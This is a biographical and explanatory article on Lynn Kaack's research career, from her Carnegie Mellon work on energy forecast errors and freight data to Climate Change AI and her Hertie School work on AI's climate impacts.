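# Lynn H. Kaack: her career from Carnegie Mellon to the Hertie School

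## Physics in Berlin and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, to 2019

Lynn H. Kaack is a researcher in climate policy and machine learning. She leads the AI and Climate Technology Policy Group at the Hertie School, a public policy school in Berlin, and co-founded and chairs Climate Change AI, an organisation for people working on machine learning and climate action, according to re:publica's speaker page *Lynn Kaack*. Climate change mitigation means reducing greenhouse gas emissions rather than adapting to a changed climate. Kaack's career combines the two fields because mitigation policy depends on numbers that governments often lack or cannot trust, such as how much gas a country will burn in five years or how many trucks use a road. Machine learning, which uses computer methods to find patterns in data and then predict or classify, is one way to get these numbers.

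Kaack earned a BSc and an MSc in physics from the Freie Universität Berlin, then a master's in machine learning and a PhD in Engineering and Public Policy from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to the announcement of her appointment by the Hertie School (2021).

Engineering and Public Policy (EPP) is a department in Carnegie Mellon's College of Engineering. It teaches people with technical training to work on what the university's *Research at EPP* calls "policy problems in which the technology matters". The department says its work takes a longer and more fundamental view than ordinary policy analysis, and may develop theory and analytical tools as well as solve a specific problem. Kaack's first paper from her doctorate fits that description well, as it offers a general method for putting error bars on forecasts and uses US energy as the test case.

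Her 2019 thesis is titled *Challenges and Prospects for Data-Driven Climate Change Mitigation*. According to the abstract in Carnegie Mellon University's *Selected Ph.D. Dissertations*, the first chapter deals with forecasts that come without any statement of their uncertainty, and the second with freight data that most governments do not collect. Kaack then tries machine learning on the freight problem, and finally surveys what artificial intelligence could do for mitigation more widely.

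### Putting probabilities on energy forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook*, which projects energy prices, production and consumption decades ahead. It includes a main projection, called the reference case, and alternative scenarios with different assumptions about factors such as economic growth or oil prices, but it gives no probabilities for any of them. A company planning a gas-fired power plant therefore can't look up the chance that gas will cost twice the projected price. This matters because the projections have sometimes been wrong by several hundred percent, as Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. Of Kaack's three co-authors, Jay Apt and M. Granger Morgan worked in her department, and Patrick McSharry worked at Oxford and at Carnegie Mellon's centre in Kigali,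 Rwanda.

They started from a 1971 idea, which was to compare each old forecast with what happened and collect the errors. If the forecaster is about as good now as in the past, the spread of those errors shows how far to trust a new forecast. Meteorologists use the same reasoning to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's likely track.

Kaack and her co-authors measured the relative error of each projection, ε = ŷ/y − 1, where ŷ is the projection and y the actual value. A projection of 110 against an outcome of 100 gives an error of +0.10. Because the error is a proportion, it can be compared across quantities with different units, such as barrels of oil and kilowatt-hours of electricity. For prices they used the logarithm, ln(ŷ/y), which treats projections of twice and half the true price as equally large misses. They then grouped the errors by horizon, the number of years ahead,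 since errors grow as the horizon lengthens.

There are several ways to turn a pile of old errors into a probability distribution, and the paper compares four:

- the past errors exactly as they stand;
- the past errors, shifted so that their median falls on the EIA's own projection;
- a normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on the projection, with the standard deviation of the past errors;
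- a normal distribution with a width that reflects how much the quantity itself moved in the past over the same number of years, which helps where the forecasting record is short.

Suppose the *Outlook* projects that the United States will consume 30 trillion cubic feet of natural gas five years from now (an invented figure). The paper's appendix gives 0.096 as the standard deviation of past five-year errors for gas consumption. The error is ε = ŷ/y − 1, where ŷ is the projection and y the actual value, so y = ŷ/(1 + ε). If the errors follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, the actual value has roughly a 68% chance of lying within one standard deviation, between 30/1.096, or about 27.4, and 30/0.904, or about 33.2 trillion cubic feet. Gas consumption is one of the easier quantities to project. For the oil price, the five-year standard deviation is 0.577 in logarithmic terms, so the same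 kind of interval runs from about 56% to 178% of the projection.

Kaack and her co-authors ranked the four methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasts for stating their uncertainty accurately. It measures the distance between the whole forecast distribution and the single value that occurred. At every possible value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will lie at or below that point, compares it with what happened (one if the outcome did, zero if it didn't), and adds up the squared gaps. Lower scores are better, and a distribution scores badly if it is in the wrong place or needlessly wide. For a forecast with only one number, the score reduces to the absolute error, so a bell curve, a handful of scenarios and a single line can all be compared on one scale.

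The test covered 18 quantities. Kaack and her co-authors built the distributions with data from 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the *Outlooks* of 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009, when the EIA updated its reference case but not its scenarios. They based the ranking on horizons of two to nine years.

The normal distribution based on past errors came first for 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second for 14. The shifted errors came first for four quantities and the bell curve of historical movements for three. The raw errors were best only for coal production and residential energy use. The normal distribution's strong performance is convenient for users, because it needs only two numbers and fits easily into other models. It is a little surprising, since the raw errors describe the past more exactly, but with so few data points much of that exactness is noise.

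The official scenarios did much worse, with the range from lowest to highest containing only 14% of the actual values on average. For every quantity, the best of the four methods beat the scenarios at the 95% confidence level. The comparison is arguably unfair, because the EIA never designed its scenarios to cover a given share of outcomes, and each usually changes only one or a few assumptions. Kaack and her coauthors acknowledge this in their appendix, but note that the EIA presented its side cases as its way of addressing uncertainty. They also ran a more lenient test that counted the farthest scenario as one standard deviation, and the best empirical method still won clearly for everything except petroleum consumption.

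Correcting the EIA's new projections for its past errors, for example by lowering them if earlier ones had been too high, gave a worse central forecast than the EIA's own for 16 of the 18 quantities. Past errors therefore helped in estimating how uncertain a projection was, but mostly not in predicting whether it would be too high or too low. The simplest forecast, that every later year will look like the last one, beat the reference case for 10 quantities, which Kaack and her coauthors attribute to the flat trends of that decade.

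The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, but the authors write that there is "no way to be sure" that the results will hold for future data. The EIA's models change, as do markets, technology and regulation. For example, the EIA projected coal prices too high for a long stretch and then too low, so the errors form two humps that a normal distribution doesn't fit. The normal distribution may also understate the chance of extreme errors. The record is short, with about 30 *Outlooks* and between 5 and 11 test cases at each of the horizons that counted.

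Evan Sherwin, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student who led the data collection for the paper, found that the years 2005 to 2014 had a disproportionate number of the largest projection errors in almost all of the 17 quantities he examined, according to his thesis abstract. Most of the test period was therefore unusually hard to predict, which probably explains some of the scenarios' poor performance. But the bell curves were tested on the same decade and based only on calmer years, and they still performed better. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the exact width of any one interval.

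Kaack and colleagues recommended that the EIA publish the standard deviation of its past errors. They also recommended that forecasters keep using scenarios, which help users understand the assumptions, but show probabilities alongside them. According to Kaack's thesis abstract, the EIA used her results in its most recent retrospective review, the report in which it checks its old projections.

### Freight, and the data nobody collects

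Kaack next studied freight, which had much less of a record to check than energy forecasts. *Decarbonizing intraregional freight systems with a focus on modal shift*, her 2018 review in *Environmental Research Letters*, puts road freight's share of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions at around 7%. She wrote it with Parth Vaishnav, Inês Azevedo, Srijana Rai and, again, Morgan, all from her department. The review drew partly on a February 2017 workshop with 30 participants from industry, universities, government and non-governmental organisations.

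The review sets out five ways to cut freight emissions: move fewer goods, load vehicles better, make vehicles more efficient, use fuel with less carbon, or move goods by a cleaner mode of transport. It concentrates on the last, which specialists call modal shift. Rail and water transport use far less energy than road transport, and the alternatives looked slow. Trucks are hard to electrify because they carry heavy loads over long distances between stops, and Kaack and Vaishnav said in Physics World's *Road freight* (2019) that most approaches to cleaner trucks involved technical problems that engineers were unlikely to solve soon.

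According to the review, freight worldwide is split around 60:40 between road and rail, and most countries are shifting from rail to road. This is partly because shippers in many places see rail as less reliable and less flexible than trucks, and switching can require a firm to reorganise its operations or invest in new infrastructure. Vaishnav also explained to Januszko (2018), in *CMU Researchers Suggest "Modal Shift" in Freight Industry To Reduce Emissions*, that American railways build their own tracks, while trucks run on public roads and do not pay the full cost of the damage they do to the roads or the environment. The team therefore proposed tolls and taxes on road freight, and investment in terminals where containers can pass quickly between train and truck, so that goods stay on rail for as long as possible. They wrote that deep emissions cuts would also require cleaner fuels and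 more efficient vehicles.

The case for rail rested partly on the difficulty of cutting truck emissions, and electric trucks have since begun to reach the roads. In a more recent study, the Dutch research firm Panteia asks whether a continued policy focus on modal shift is still justified as road freight decarbonises, since such policies largely assume that other modes are inherently cleaner. This is a reasonable challenge to the review's policy conclusion, but it doesn't affect the other main finding, about data.

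The team assembled figures on road, rail and water freight for 157 countries from 2000 to 2017, measured in tonne-kilometres (one tonne carried one kilometre). Only 75 of these countries reported any road data. Kaack wrote in her thesis abstract that the literature still lacked a systematic analysis of how much modal shift could achieve, partly because public, standardised data were missing. She and Vaishnav told Physics World that the gap in the data had astonished them. They suggested that it exists because trucking is split among many operators who are reluctant to collect and share data, so governments have to run expensive surveys. They were working on a proof of concept to see whether passively collected data and new computing methods could help fill the gap.

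### Counting trucks from space

Kaack published the proof of concept the same year with Morgan and George Chen, who worked at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. In *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (2019), they set out to estimate the traffic on a road from a satellite image. The method is appealing because a satellite can cover many roads at once, including those where no government has installed a counter.

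The first of the method's two parts uses a neural network (a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples) to find the trucks in an image. The researchers compared three ready-made detection networks and kept the one with the smallest counting error, which was also the fastest. A filter based on road maps then discards trucks in car parks or on other roads. Kaack and her co-authors labelled the training images themselves because the one large public collection proved too inaccurate. Their US training set contained 2,050 trucks, in images that showed details as small as 31 centimetres.

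The second part deals with time. An image freezes one instant, whereas road planners want the annual average daily truck traffic, the number of trucks that pass on an average day of the year. The paper estimates it as

daily traffic ≈ (c / t) × (1 / f)

where c is the number of trucks in the image, t is the time a truck needs to drive the length of the visible road, and f is a factor for how busy that hour, weekday and month usually are compared with the yearly average.

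In an example with invented numbers, a satellite image shows 40 trucks on 13 miles of highway. At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers that distance in 0.2 hours, so a counter at the end of the stretch would register 40 trucks in that time, or 200 an hour and 4,800 a day. But the satellite passed over at a busy time, when traffic typically runs at 1.2 times the average. Dividing by 1.2 gives 4,000 trucks a day. The method's weak spot is missed trucks, because each truck in the image stands for 100 a day. A detector that misses ten of the 40 lowers the estimate to 3,000.

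Because f cannot be calculated for a country without traffic counts, the researchers estimated it using data from the New York Thruway, California, Brazil and Germany. They tested how well a model built on three of these places predicted the fourth. Daily patterns carried over well, but Sunday traffic did not, because Germany restricts truck driving on Sundays. Models built without German data predicted too many German trucks on Sundays, and a model that included German data predicted too few in the other regions. To express the uncertainty, the researchers drew many random values for speed and f, computed the traffic for each, and reported the median and the interquartile range, which is the middle half of the results.

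They tested the full system on 14 new images, 11 from the New York Thruway and 3 from California, which showed 541 trucks on the road. In about half of the cases, the count from ground sensors fell inside the interquartile range or very close to it. This is a reasonable result, since an interquartile range should contain the true value only half the time. A clearer fault is that the detector undercounted trucks in most images, which lowers the estimates. The researchers make no statistical claim because the sample is too small.

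Brazil was the harder test and the more relevant one, because the method is meant for countries without traffic counters. On three images of one stretch of the BR-116 highway, the detector trained on American images missed many trucks, and every traffic estimate came out too low. The landscape looked similar, but Brazilian tractor units are boxier. Further training on 2,027 Brazilian examples improved the counts somewhat, though the traffic estimates then varied much more from image to image. The ground truth was also uncertain. The Brazilian agency's counts for that stretch averaged 3,427 trucks a day in 2015 and 2,081 in 2017, and the 2017 figure came from only 21 days of counting.

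The satellite method still requires someone to label local trucks and know the local labour laws, and turning truck counts into tonne-kilometres would require further assumptions about what the trucks carry. Kaack and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that conventional figures are less reliable than they look. When the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics changed its method, its estimate of national road freight rose by more than a quarter, and policymakers had presumably been relying on the old number without error bars. Kaack had made much the same criticism of energy projections in her 2017 paper.

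### How she came to machine learning

Kaack told the Future of Life Institute's climate podcast *Not Cool Ep 16* (2019) that she got into machine learning and statistics "on the side of my PhD, initially for ...". She had also noticed that people in climate policy were not using the growing number of large data sources. Combining machine learning with the methods her own field had developed for mitigation turned out to be fruitful.

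Kaack's work benefited from being at Carnegie Mellon, which she described in an interview with Jungblut (2020), in *Climate Change AI*, as a main centre of AI research that highly values collaboration between disciplines. She studied machine learning during the doctorate and wrote the last two chapters of her thesis on AI and climate change. One is the truck study. The other surveys how AI methods could improve engineering, policy and socioeconomic research on mitigation, identifies the main barriers, and proposes a research agenda. In its abstract, she argues that careful algorithm design and knowledge of the subject are equally necessary for such work. The difficulty of predicting German Sunday traffic from Californian data illustrates the point.

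Writing those chapters persuaded her that the two communities needed far more contact with each other. By the time the truck paper appeared, she was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich and had met the AI researchers she would start Climate Change AI with.

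## ETH Zurich and the founding of Climate Change AI, 2018 to 2021

The AI researchers whom Kaack had met came together in December 2018 at a lunch during NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. David Rolnick, a mathematician who worked on the theory of machine learning, gathered about 40 people there to talk about climate change. He told the Future of Life Institute that the project grew out of conversations with Yoshua Bengio and others at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. One of the speakers was Priya Donti, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who used machine learning to help power grids take in more wind and solar power. She recalled in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that Rolnick emailed her during the conference. He wanted the lunch to help people who had never worked on climate change get started.

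Kaack told Jungblut that she instead met the group through a colleague, whom she did not name, and that they then wrote the paper that laid the foundation for Climate Change AI (CCAI).

The three founders agree on the events but describe starting from different problems. Rolnick saw many people in machine learning who were desperate to do good with their skills and did not know how. Kaack started from the unused data she had noticed in climate policy. Donti told Ezeilo in *Tributaries with Subak* that she already worked in both fields and sometimes felt isolated. Rolnick also said he knew far too little about the separate fields to judge which climate problems suited machine learning, so he needed co-authors who could. Donti knew power grids, and Kaack knew transport and mitigation policy.

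### The 2019 paper

The group released *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) in June 2019. The paper has 22 authors from 16 institutions, including Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Andrew Ng of Stanford. The best-known authors gave expert advice, while Kaack and 11 others researched and wrote the chapters. Rolnick conceived the paper and edited it with Donti, Kaack and Kelly Kochanski, a doctoral student in snow and polar science.

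"Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" has 13 chapters in three groups. Mitigation covers the sources of emissions, such as electricity, transport, buildings and industry. Adaptation covers the changes that society can no longer avoid, and includes climate prediction and disaster management. "Tools for action" covers less direct ways to help, for example in finance, education or policymaking. Kaack said that she and her coauthors mostly followed the usual divisions of the climate literature and added the tools chapters themselves.

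Three labels describe the individual applications. "High leverage" marks bottlenecks that climate experts have identified and that are especially well suited to machine learning. "Long-term" marks applications that will have their main effect after 2040. The third label was at first "high risk". Rolnick said this could mean that a technology might never work, emissions might not fall, or there might be harmful side effects. Kaack gave the example of biofuel crops that take land and water away from food.

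In a revision that November, the authors changed the third label to "uncertain impact" and removed unproven technology from its definition. This was an improvement because the risk that a technology may fail is different from the risk that it may succeed and raise emissions. Nuclear fusion is now labeled only "high leverage" and "long-term". Finding methane leaks in gas pipelines is labeled both "high leverage" and "uncertain impact", since a cleaner gas network could prolong the use of gas.

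Donti told Climate Change AI's *CCAI Core Team Profile* (2023) that the authors began with the hypothesis that AI could help and tested it against the literature and in talks with experts. They then left out areas where they thought AI was irrelevant. Rolnick's example was hydrofluorocarbons, gases with a strong warming effect, where cuts would matter a great deal but machine learning had no clear role. The long list of applications therefore doesn't show how much of the climate problem machine learning could solve. The labels also rest partly on the authors' "subjective evaluation". The paper is best read as a research agenda from 2019, and many of its examples are small academic demonstrations that use methods from the 2010s.

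### The transport chapter

Kaack wrote the chapter on transport and co-wrote the one on buildings and cities with Nikola Milojevic-Dupont, a researcher in Berlin. Transport causes about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and freight accounts for roughly half of that. Kaack organised the transport chapter around four ways to reduce these emissions, much as she had organised her 2018 review, which covered only freight.

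Companies can reduce transport activity by bundling shipments and planning routes so that trucks don't drive home empty. Machine learning can group suppliers that are close together and ship to the same places, and predict when goods will arrive. Kaack labelled this "high leverage". She gave the same label to demand modelling, which can help fill data gaps like the one she had found in freight. Her truck counts from satellite images fall into this category.

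One of her examples for vehicle efficiency is a camera system that inspects passing freight trains. Large gaps between containers create drag, and computer vision can spot badly loaded trains so that the operator can rearrange the load to save fuel.

The third strategy is to replace fossil fuels, mainly through electric vehicles. If most drivers plug in their cars when they get home from work, demand for electricity jumps in the early evening. Machine learning can predict this pattern from meter data and help spread the charging over the night. It can also predict how a battery will age. However, Kaack noted that academic models relied on laboratory data, while industry had data from real use but lagged in modelling.

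Moving passengers and freight from road to rail depends heavily on reliability. A shipper who doesn't know when a train will arrive can't book the truck for the last few miles. Better arrival predictions would help, as would predictions of where the track will wear out. Kaack added that image recognition can help the police catch overloaded trucks. Road hauliers can undercut rail by breaking rules that governments enforce loosely.

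Many of these gains can disappear through rebound effects, in which people use a service more because it has become cheaper or easier. Self-driving cars are the clearest case. If automated driving cut emissions per kilometre by 15% (an invented figure), total emissions would fall only if the distance driven rose by less than about 18% (1/0.85 − 1). Kaack thought a large increase was possible, because people who no longer have to steer may give up the bus or train.

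Ride-hailing has a similar problem. The car drives to the passenger and on to the next one, so it often covers more distance than the passenger's own car would have. It could still lower emissions if it is electric or if several strangers share it. Video meetings may replace trips or create contacts that lead to more of them. Kaack marked all of these effects as uncertain, and argued that companies and governments should put emissions first while a service is young, before cities become locked into a polluting version. Companies would otherwise optimise for cost. Sometimes that also cuts emissions, as when predictive maintenance makes rail cheaper, but often the two goals conflict.

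### From volunteers to a non-profit

The founders set up Climate Change AI the month the paper came out. They had expected interest, but Donti recalled hundreds of people queuing for their first workshop, at the ICML conference in mid-2019. Rolnick was a lead organiser of the first climate workshops at three leading AI conferences that year, according to MIT Technology Review's *David Rolnick* (2021). The workshops combined invited talks with short research papers, and by March 2021 the group also ran regular webinars, a team member said in AIhub's *Interview with Konstantin Klemmer talking Climate Change AI and geographic data research* (2021). The online workshops drew around 2,000 participants each, Donti told Ezeilo.

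Climate Change AI (CCAI) says it became a US non-profit on June 14, 2021. Kaack had said in early 2020 that the group wanted to fund research, and in August 2021 it opened a $2 million grants programme. It announced the first winners in May 2022 and opened a second round that November. Its first summer school took place in August 2022, and 10,000 people registered for the 2023 session. In March 2023 Donti was executive director of a mostly volunteer team and was looking for money to hire staff.

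These numbers show that the founders were right about the demand, but give little indication of any effect on emissions. Donti said in 2023 that the organisation wanted better routes to deployment so that projects would have an effect in practice. The clearest influence so far is on policy. She told Schmidt Sciences that the 2019 paper had informed funding programmes at ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, and at Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, and that the British government had cited it as the reason for including climate in its national AI strategy.

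In 2026 the three founders still run CCAI as its board of directors and share the title of chair. Kaack is also co-lead for the public sector. Rolnick is an assistant professor at McGill University and Mila, and Donti is one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A large volunteer team organises the events, courses and grants. Azevedo, Kaack's co-author on the freight review and one of Donti's doctoral advisers, sits on the advisory board.

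One of CCAI's guiding principles is that machine learning is "not a silver bullet" and should add to other climate action without drawing attention away from it. The phrase comes from the 2019 paper, which notes that society had left many useful climate technologies unused for years. The journal version, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2022), adds that machine learning can make climate change worse, for instance by speeding up the search for oil and gas. Kaack took up that subject in separate papers in 2020 and 2022.

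In her February 2020 interview with Jungblut, Kaack described financial and regulatory incentives from policymakers as fundamental, because many climate measures, and the AI tools that serve them, are harder to carry out without them. A second obstacle was data, which companies often withhold for competitive reasons. Even a good method also has to fit into the systems that a grid operator or a ministry already uses. To help with the data, CCAI published a wish list of missing datasets matched to the paper's applications. Governments had to provide the incentives, and Kaack's research in Zurich dealt with how to study them.

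### Reading company reports by machine

Kaack was a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer in the Energy Politics Group at ETH Zurich, which some later biographies call the Energy Technology and Policy Group. In October 2019 she described her work there as using machine learning to find ways of cutting transport emissions and to study how renewable energy technologies develop and which policies promote them. Much of the evidence on policy is in long documents that people have to read one by one, and in two of her projects she tried to turn such texts into data.

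In *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021), Friederich, Kaack and colleagues studied how much European companies tell investors about the risks they face from climate change. Earlier manual studies had covered only the 40 or 50 largest firms. They presented their work at a CCAI workshop, and one of them, Alexandra Luccioni, had also co-written the 2019 paper.

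They divided the risks into five types. The two physical types are acute risks from extreme weather and chronic risks from slow changes such as shifting rainfall. The other three come from the transition to a low-carbon economy, through new policies and laws, changing technology and markets, or damage to a company's reputation. Student assistants labelled paragraphs in 120 annual reports after a keyword search had picked out the relevant pages. Only 97 of the 40,975 paragraphs in the test set disclosed a risk.

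The researchers compared three classifiers and chose RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, which they trained further on a few hundred labelled paragraphs. They judged it on precision (the share of flagged paragraphs that really disclose a risk) and recall (the share of real disclosures that the model finds). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

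On the simplest task, risk or no risk, the model had a precision of 0.695 and a recall of 0.423, for an F1 of 0.526. It found about 41 of the 97 disclosures in the test set and raised about 18 false alarms. Sorting disclosures into the five types was harder, with an average F1 of 0.369. The yes-or-no task was also hard for people. When the researchers reviewed their own preliminary labels for it, the precision was only 0.59.

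They then ran the model on 4,498 reports from 337 companies over 20 years. Mentions of climate risk grew slowly until 2015 and rapidly afterwards, and by 2019 the model found about three times as many transition risks as physical ones. The growth came mainly from policy and reputation risks.

The ratio of three to one is doubtful because the model's error rates differ so much by risk type. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of paragraphs the model flags for each real one. This is 0.286/0.093, or about three, for reputation risks and 0.393/0.846, or less than half, for acute physical risks. The model therefore overcounted reputation risks and missed most acute physical ones, at least on the small test set. The rise over time is more believable, provided the error rates stayed about the same each year. Friederich and colleagues listed the uncertainty of the predictions as a topic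 for future work.

Reporting rose markedly in France, which had made disclosure mandatory, but also in the United Kingdom, and more slowly in Germany and Switzerland. Many European rules date from 2015 or later, so policy probably played a part, but the authors wrote that showing this would require properly comparing firms with and without a given rule. Better disclosure would also not necessarily change where investors put their money.

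### Marking up climate laws

The second project dealt with the content of climate laws. Researchers often measure climate policy by counting laws or comparing targets, which leaves out much of what makes a law effective, such as whom it binds, who monitors compliance and what happens to those who break it. *Uncovering policy designs*, an undated article in the magazine *EU Research*, describes the project as it stood when Kaack was still a postdoc. In the article, she explained that students in her group spent weeks marking up texts by hand, so they could analyse only small selections of policies.

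Sebastian Sewerin, a political scientist and senior researcher in the group, led the work with Kaack. It probably began in 2019 or 2020. *POLIcy design ANNotAtions (POLIANNA)*, the data record by Sewerin, Kaack and Küttel (2023), lists funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and from ETH seed grant SEED-24 19-2, whose number suggests a 2019 funding round. The team started with American federal policies and a selection of European ones, but the finished dataset contains only EU laws.

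*Towards understanding policy design through text-as-data approaches* (Sewerin, Kaack and colleagues, 2023) describes POLIANNA, a dataset of 18 EU laws on climate change mitigation and renewable energy, split into 412 articles, with 20,577 marked passages. Most passages are no longer than three words. Each has a label from one of three groups: the type of instrument (a subsidy or a tax incentive, for example), the design of the policy (its targets, deadlines, sanctions and actors), and the technologies it addresses. In a sentence requiring member states to reach a certain share of renewable energy by 2030, an annotator would mark "member states" as the addressee and the share as a quantitative target.

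Two trained annotators read every article independently, and a third person, usually Sewerin or Kaack, settled the differences. The annotators worked more than 600 hours on the project, including time spent developing the labels. One reader using the finished scheme would need more than six hours to annotate a typical law, and at least 1,800 hours to annotate 300 laws, the scale needed to compare policies statistically.

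The annotators often disagreed. When one person's markings were scored against another's, the F1 was 0.37 if both had to choose exactly the same words and label, and 0.49 if overlapping passages counted. Agreement was high for references to other laws (0.80), which have a standard format, and low for money and other resources (0.28). Even after the same training, annotators' scores against the final version ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. A program trained on these labels would learn from inconsistent examples, so Sewerin and colleagues mainly proposed tools that suggest relevant passages to a human reader. They expected only some of the labels to be suitable for full automation.

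Generative AI has since made large-scale coding much easier. *ClimateGen* uses it to classify more than 3,400 expansions of climate policy in 23 wealthy democracies between 1990 and 2022. It builds on the International Energy Agency's policy database. POLIANNA instead records the exact words in the law that support each label, which makes it useful for checking automated systems as well as training them. When the POLIANNA paper appeared in December 2023, Kaack had been at the Hertie School for more than two years.

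## Research and teaching at the Hertie School since 2021

The Hertie School announced Kaack's appointment as Assistant Professor of Computer Science and Public Policy on 3 May 2021, and she joined that August. The school trains people for leading positions in government, business and civil society. The Hertie Foundation set it up in 2003 and remains its main funder. Mark Hallerberg, the acting president, said that Kaack's work would be an integral part of the school's new Master of Data Science for Public Policy.

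Kaack planned her first course on AI and climate change. She told the Hertie School that she had been considering the idea for several years and wanted to train students in an area that needs skills from several disciplines. She had put together much the same education for herself at Carnegie Mellon. She said that AI could help with basic research and engineering, but that its role in policy analysis and planning interested her most.

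According to its page at the Hertie School, Kaack's AI and Climate Technology Policy Group uses statistics and machine learning to inform mitigation policy in the energy sector. The group also studies AI policy, including the governance questions raised by using AI for climate action. Kaack has done the first kind of work since her doctorate. Her main contribution on AI policy is *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation*, which appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in June 2022. She and her co-authors submitted it in April 2021, while she was still in Zurich.

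### Three ways AI affects emissions

The paper grew out of *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (2020), a shorter paper that Kaack wrote with Donti, Rolnick and Emma Strubell for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Strubell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, had estimated that the largest AI models could be responsible for as much carbon dioxide as a car emits in its lifetime. The shorter paper discussed applications of AI that help the climate, those that harm it or might do so, and the energy that AI uses. The four authors pointed out that the energy use of a single model is fairly easy to measure, while hardly any data existed on the effects of applications. They still expected the applications to have much larger effects than the energy use, both good and bad.

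For the 2022 paper, the four brought in George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency (IEA) and Felix Creutzig of the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change (MCC) and the Technical University of Berlin. They kept the main argument and some of the examples, such as oil exploration and self-driving cars. They also borrowed a distinction between an application's immediate and long-term effects from older research on digital technology, and this distinction gave them three categories.

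**Computing-related impacts** are emissions from the electricity AI uses and from making, moving and disposing of its hardware. These are the easiest to measure, at least for one model on one machine, but the total is harder to measure because it depends on how often people use the model. Developing a model takes the most energy, since researchers train many versions, but they do this rarely. A single use takes very little energy, but a social media company may run a model billions of times a day. Companies seldom disclose usage patterns, and when the paper came out, data-centre operators did not publish the share of their computing that went to machine learning.

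**Application impacts** are the changes in emissions caused directly by what an AI system is used for. Software that controls a building's heating can save energy, and software that helps find oil can make extraction cheaper. Measuring these impacts requires estimating what would have happened without the AI. If the building's owner would otherwise have bought a simpler controller, only the difference in emissions between the two controllers counts. Kaack and her co-authors found no established method for this. The only overall estimates came from private companies that sold machine learning services and had not disclosed all their methods.

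**System-level impacts** are wider changes in behaviour, demand or technology. Kaack and her co-authors thought these might matter most and were the hardest to assess. The large energy and climate models mostly left out digital technology. The US Energy Information Administration, whose forecasts Kaack had tested in 2017, was a partial exception because it had included self-driving vehicles in its scenarios.

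A self-driving car has all three kinds of impact. Suppose that an ordinary car emits 2,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, and that the computing for a self-driving version adds 100 kilograms (all the figures in this example are invented). The software also drives more smoothly, which cuts fuel use by 15% and saves 300 kilograms. Including this application impact turns a 100-kilogram increase into a 200-kilogram reduction. But suppose the owner then drives 30% more, which is a rebound effect. Emissions from fuel and computing both rise with distance, so the total becomes 1.3 × (1,700 + 100), or 2,340 kilograms, which is 340 more than the ordinary car emitted.

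The answer changes sign twice as the analysis widens, which is the best reason to look beyond electricity. Even the last figure leaves out what Kaack and her co-authors call lock-in. If many people switch to such cars, a city may build roads instead of railways, and its residents will then depend on cars for decades. Lock-in can also benefit the climate if AI helps a cleaner technology reach the market first.

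### What a regulator can do without good numbers

A regulator can read a data centre's electricity use from a meter but has no similar way to count the car journeys that happened because of AI. The larger categories may be of little use to a government if nobody can measure them.

Kaack and her co-authors answered that many useful policies don't require an estimate of AI's effect. A carbon price makes every extra kilometre in a petrol car more expensive, whether or not software caused the trip, so it also limits rebound effects. They listed carbon pricing, efficiency standards for data centres and research funding for climate applications among the policies governments could introduce immediately. Governments could also start developing rules that require companies to report the emissions from their uses of AI. Where exact figures were unavailable, a company could give an order of magnitude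 or a description. They thought some other ideas needed more analysis first, including how to build a climate assessment into the regulation of new AI technologies.

The argument works well for carbon pricing if the price is high enough to change what people do. It is weaker for reporting. A company that sells software to oil producers can choose a baseline that makes its contribution look small, and a regulator without an agreed method will struggle to object. Kaack and her co-authors were aware of some of these problems and warned that companies might hide emissions in cloud services. Kaack also told MCC that if researchers could quantify the effects better, governments could introduce reporting obligations, set funding priorities and create incentives for helpful applications. Here she partly concedes the objection, because choosing which applications to fund requires some idea of how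 much each one helps.

That July, Kaack said in ZEIT ONLINE that not everyone needs to understand algorithms, but people should know where AI is used and how it affects the climate, according to a translation by the Hertie School.

### Data centres since 2022

The paper's energy figures are now out of date. It put the information and communications sector at about 1.4% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, and large data centres at 0.1 to 0.2%. It roughly estimated that machine learning made up less than a quarter of the work in those centres, or at most about 0.05% of global emissions. It also reported that data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their workload had grown by 550%, because the equipment had become much more efficient.

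Efficiency has not kept up since then. In *Why your work matters for climate in more ways than you think*, a 2024 talk to machine learning researchers, Donti showed an estimate based on IEA figures that data centres' electricity use would more than double between 2019 and 2026. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) that the agency now projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for around three quarters of the increase.

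This makes computing a much larger part of the problem than it was in 2022, but it doesn't overturn the paper's main argument. At an assumed 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 1,000 terawatt-hours would cause 450 million tonnes of emissions, about 0.9% of the 50 billion tonnes that the paper's figures imply for the whole world. If the use of AI raised or lowered emissions elsewhere by 1%, that change would exceed the emissions from all the world's data centres. It is still uncertain whether AI has an effect that large, and in which direction.

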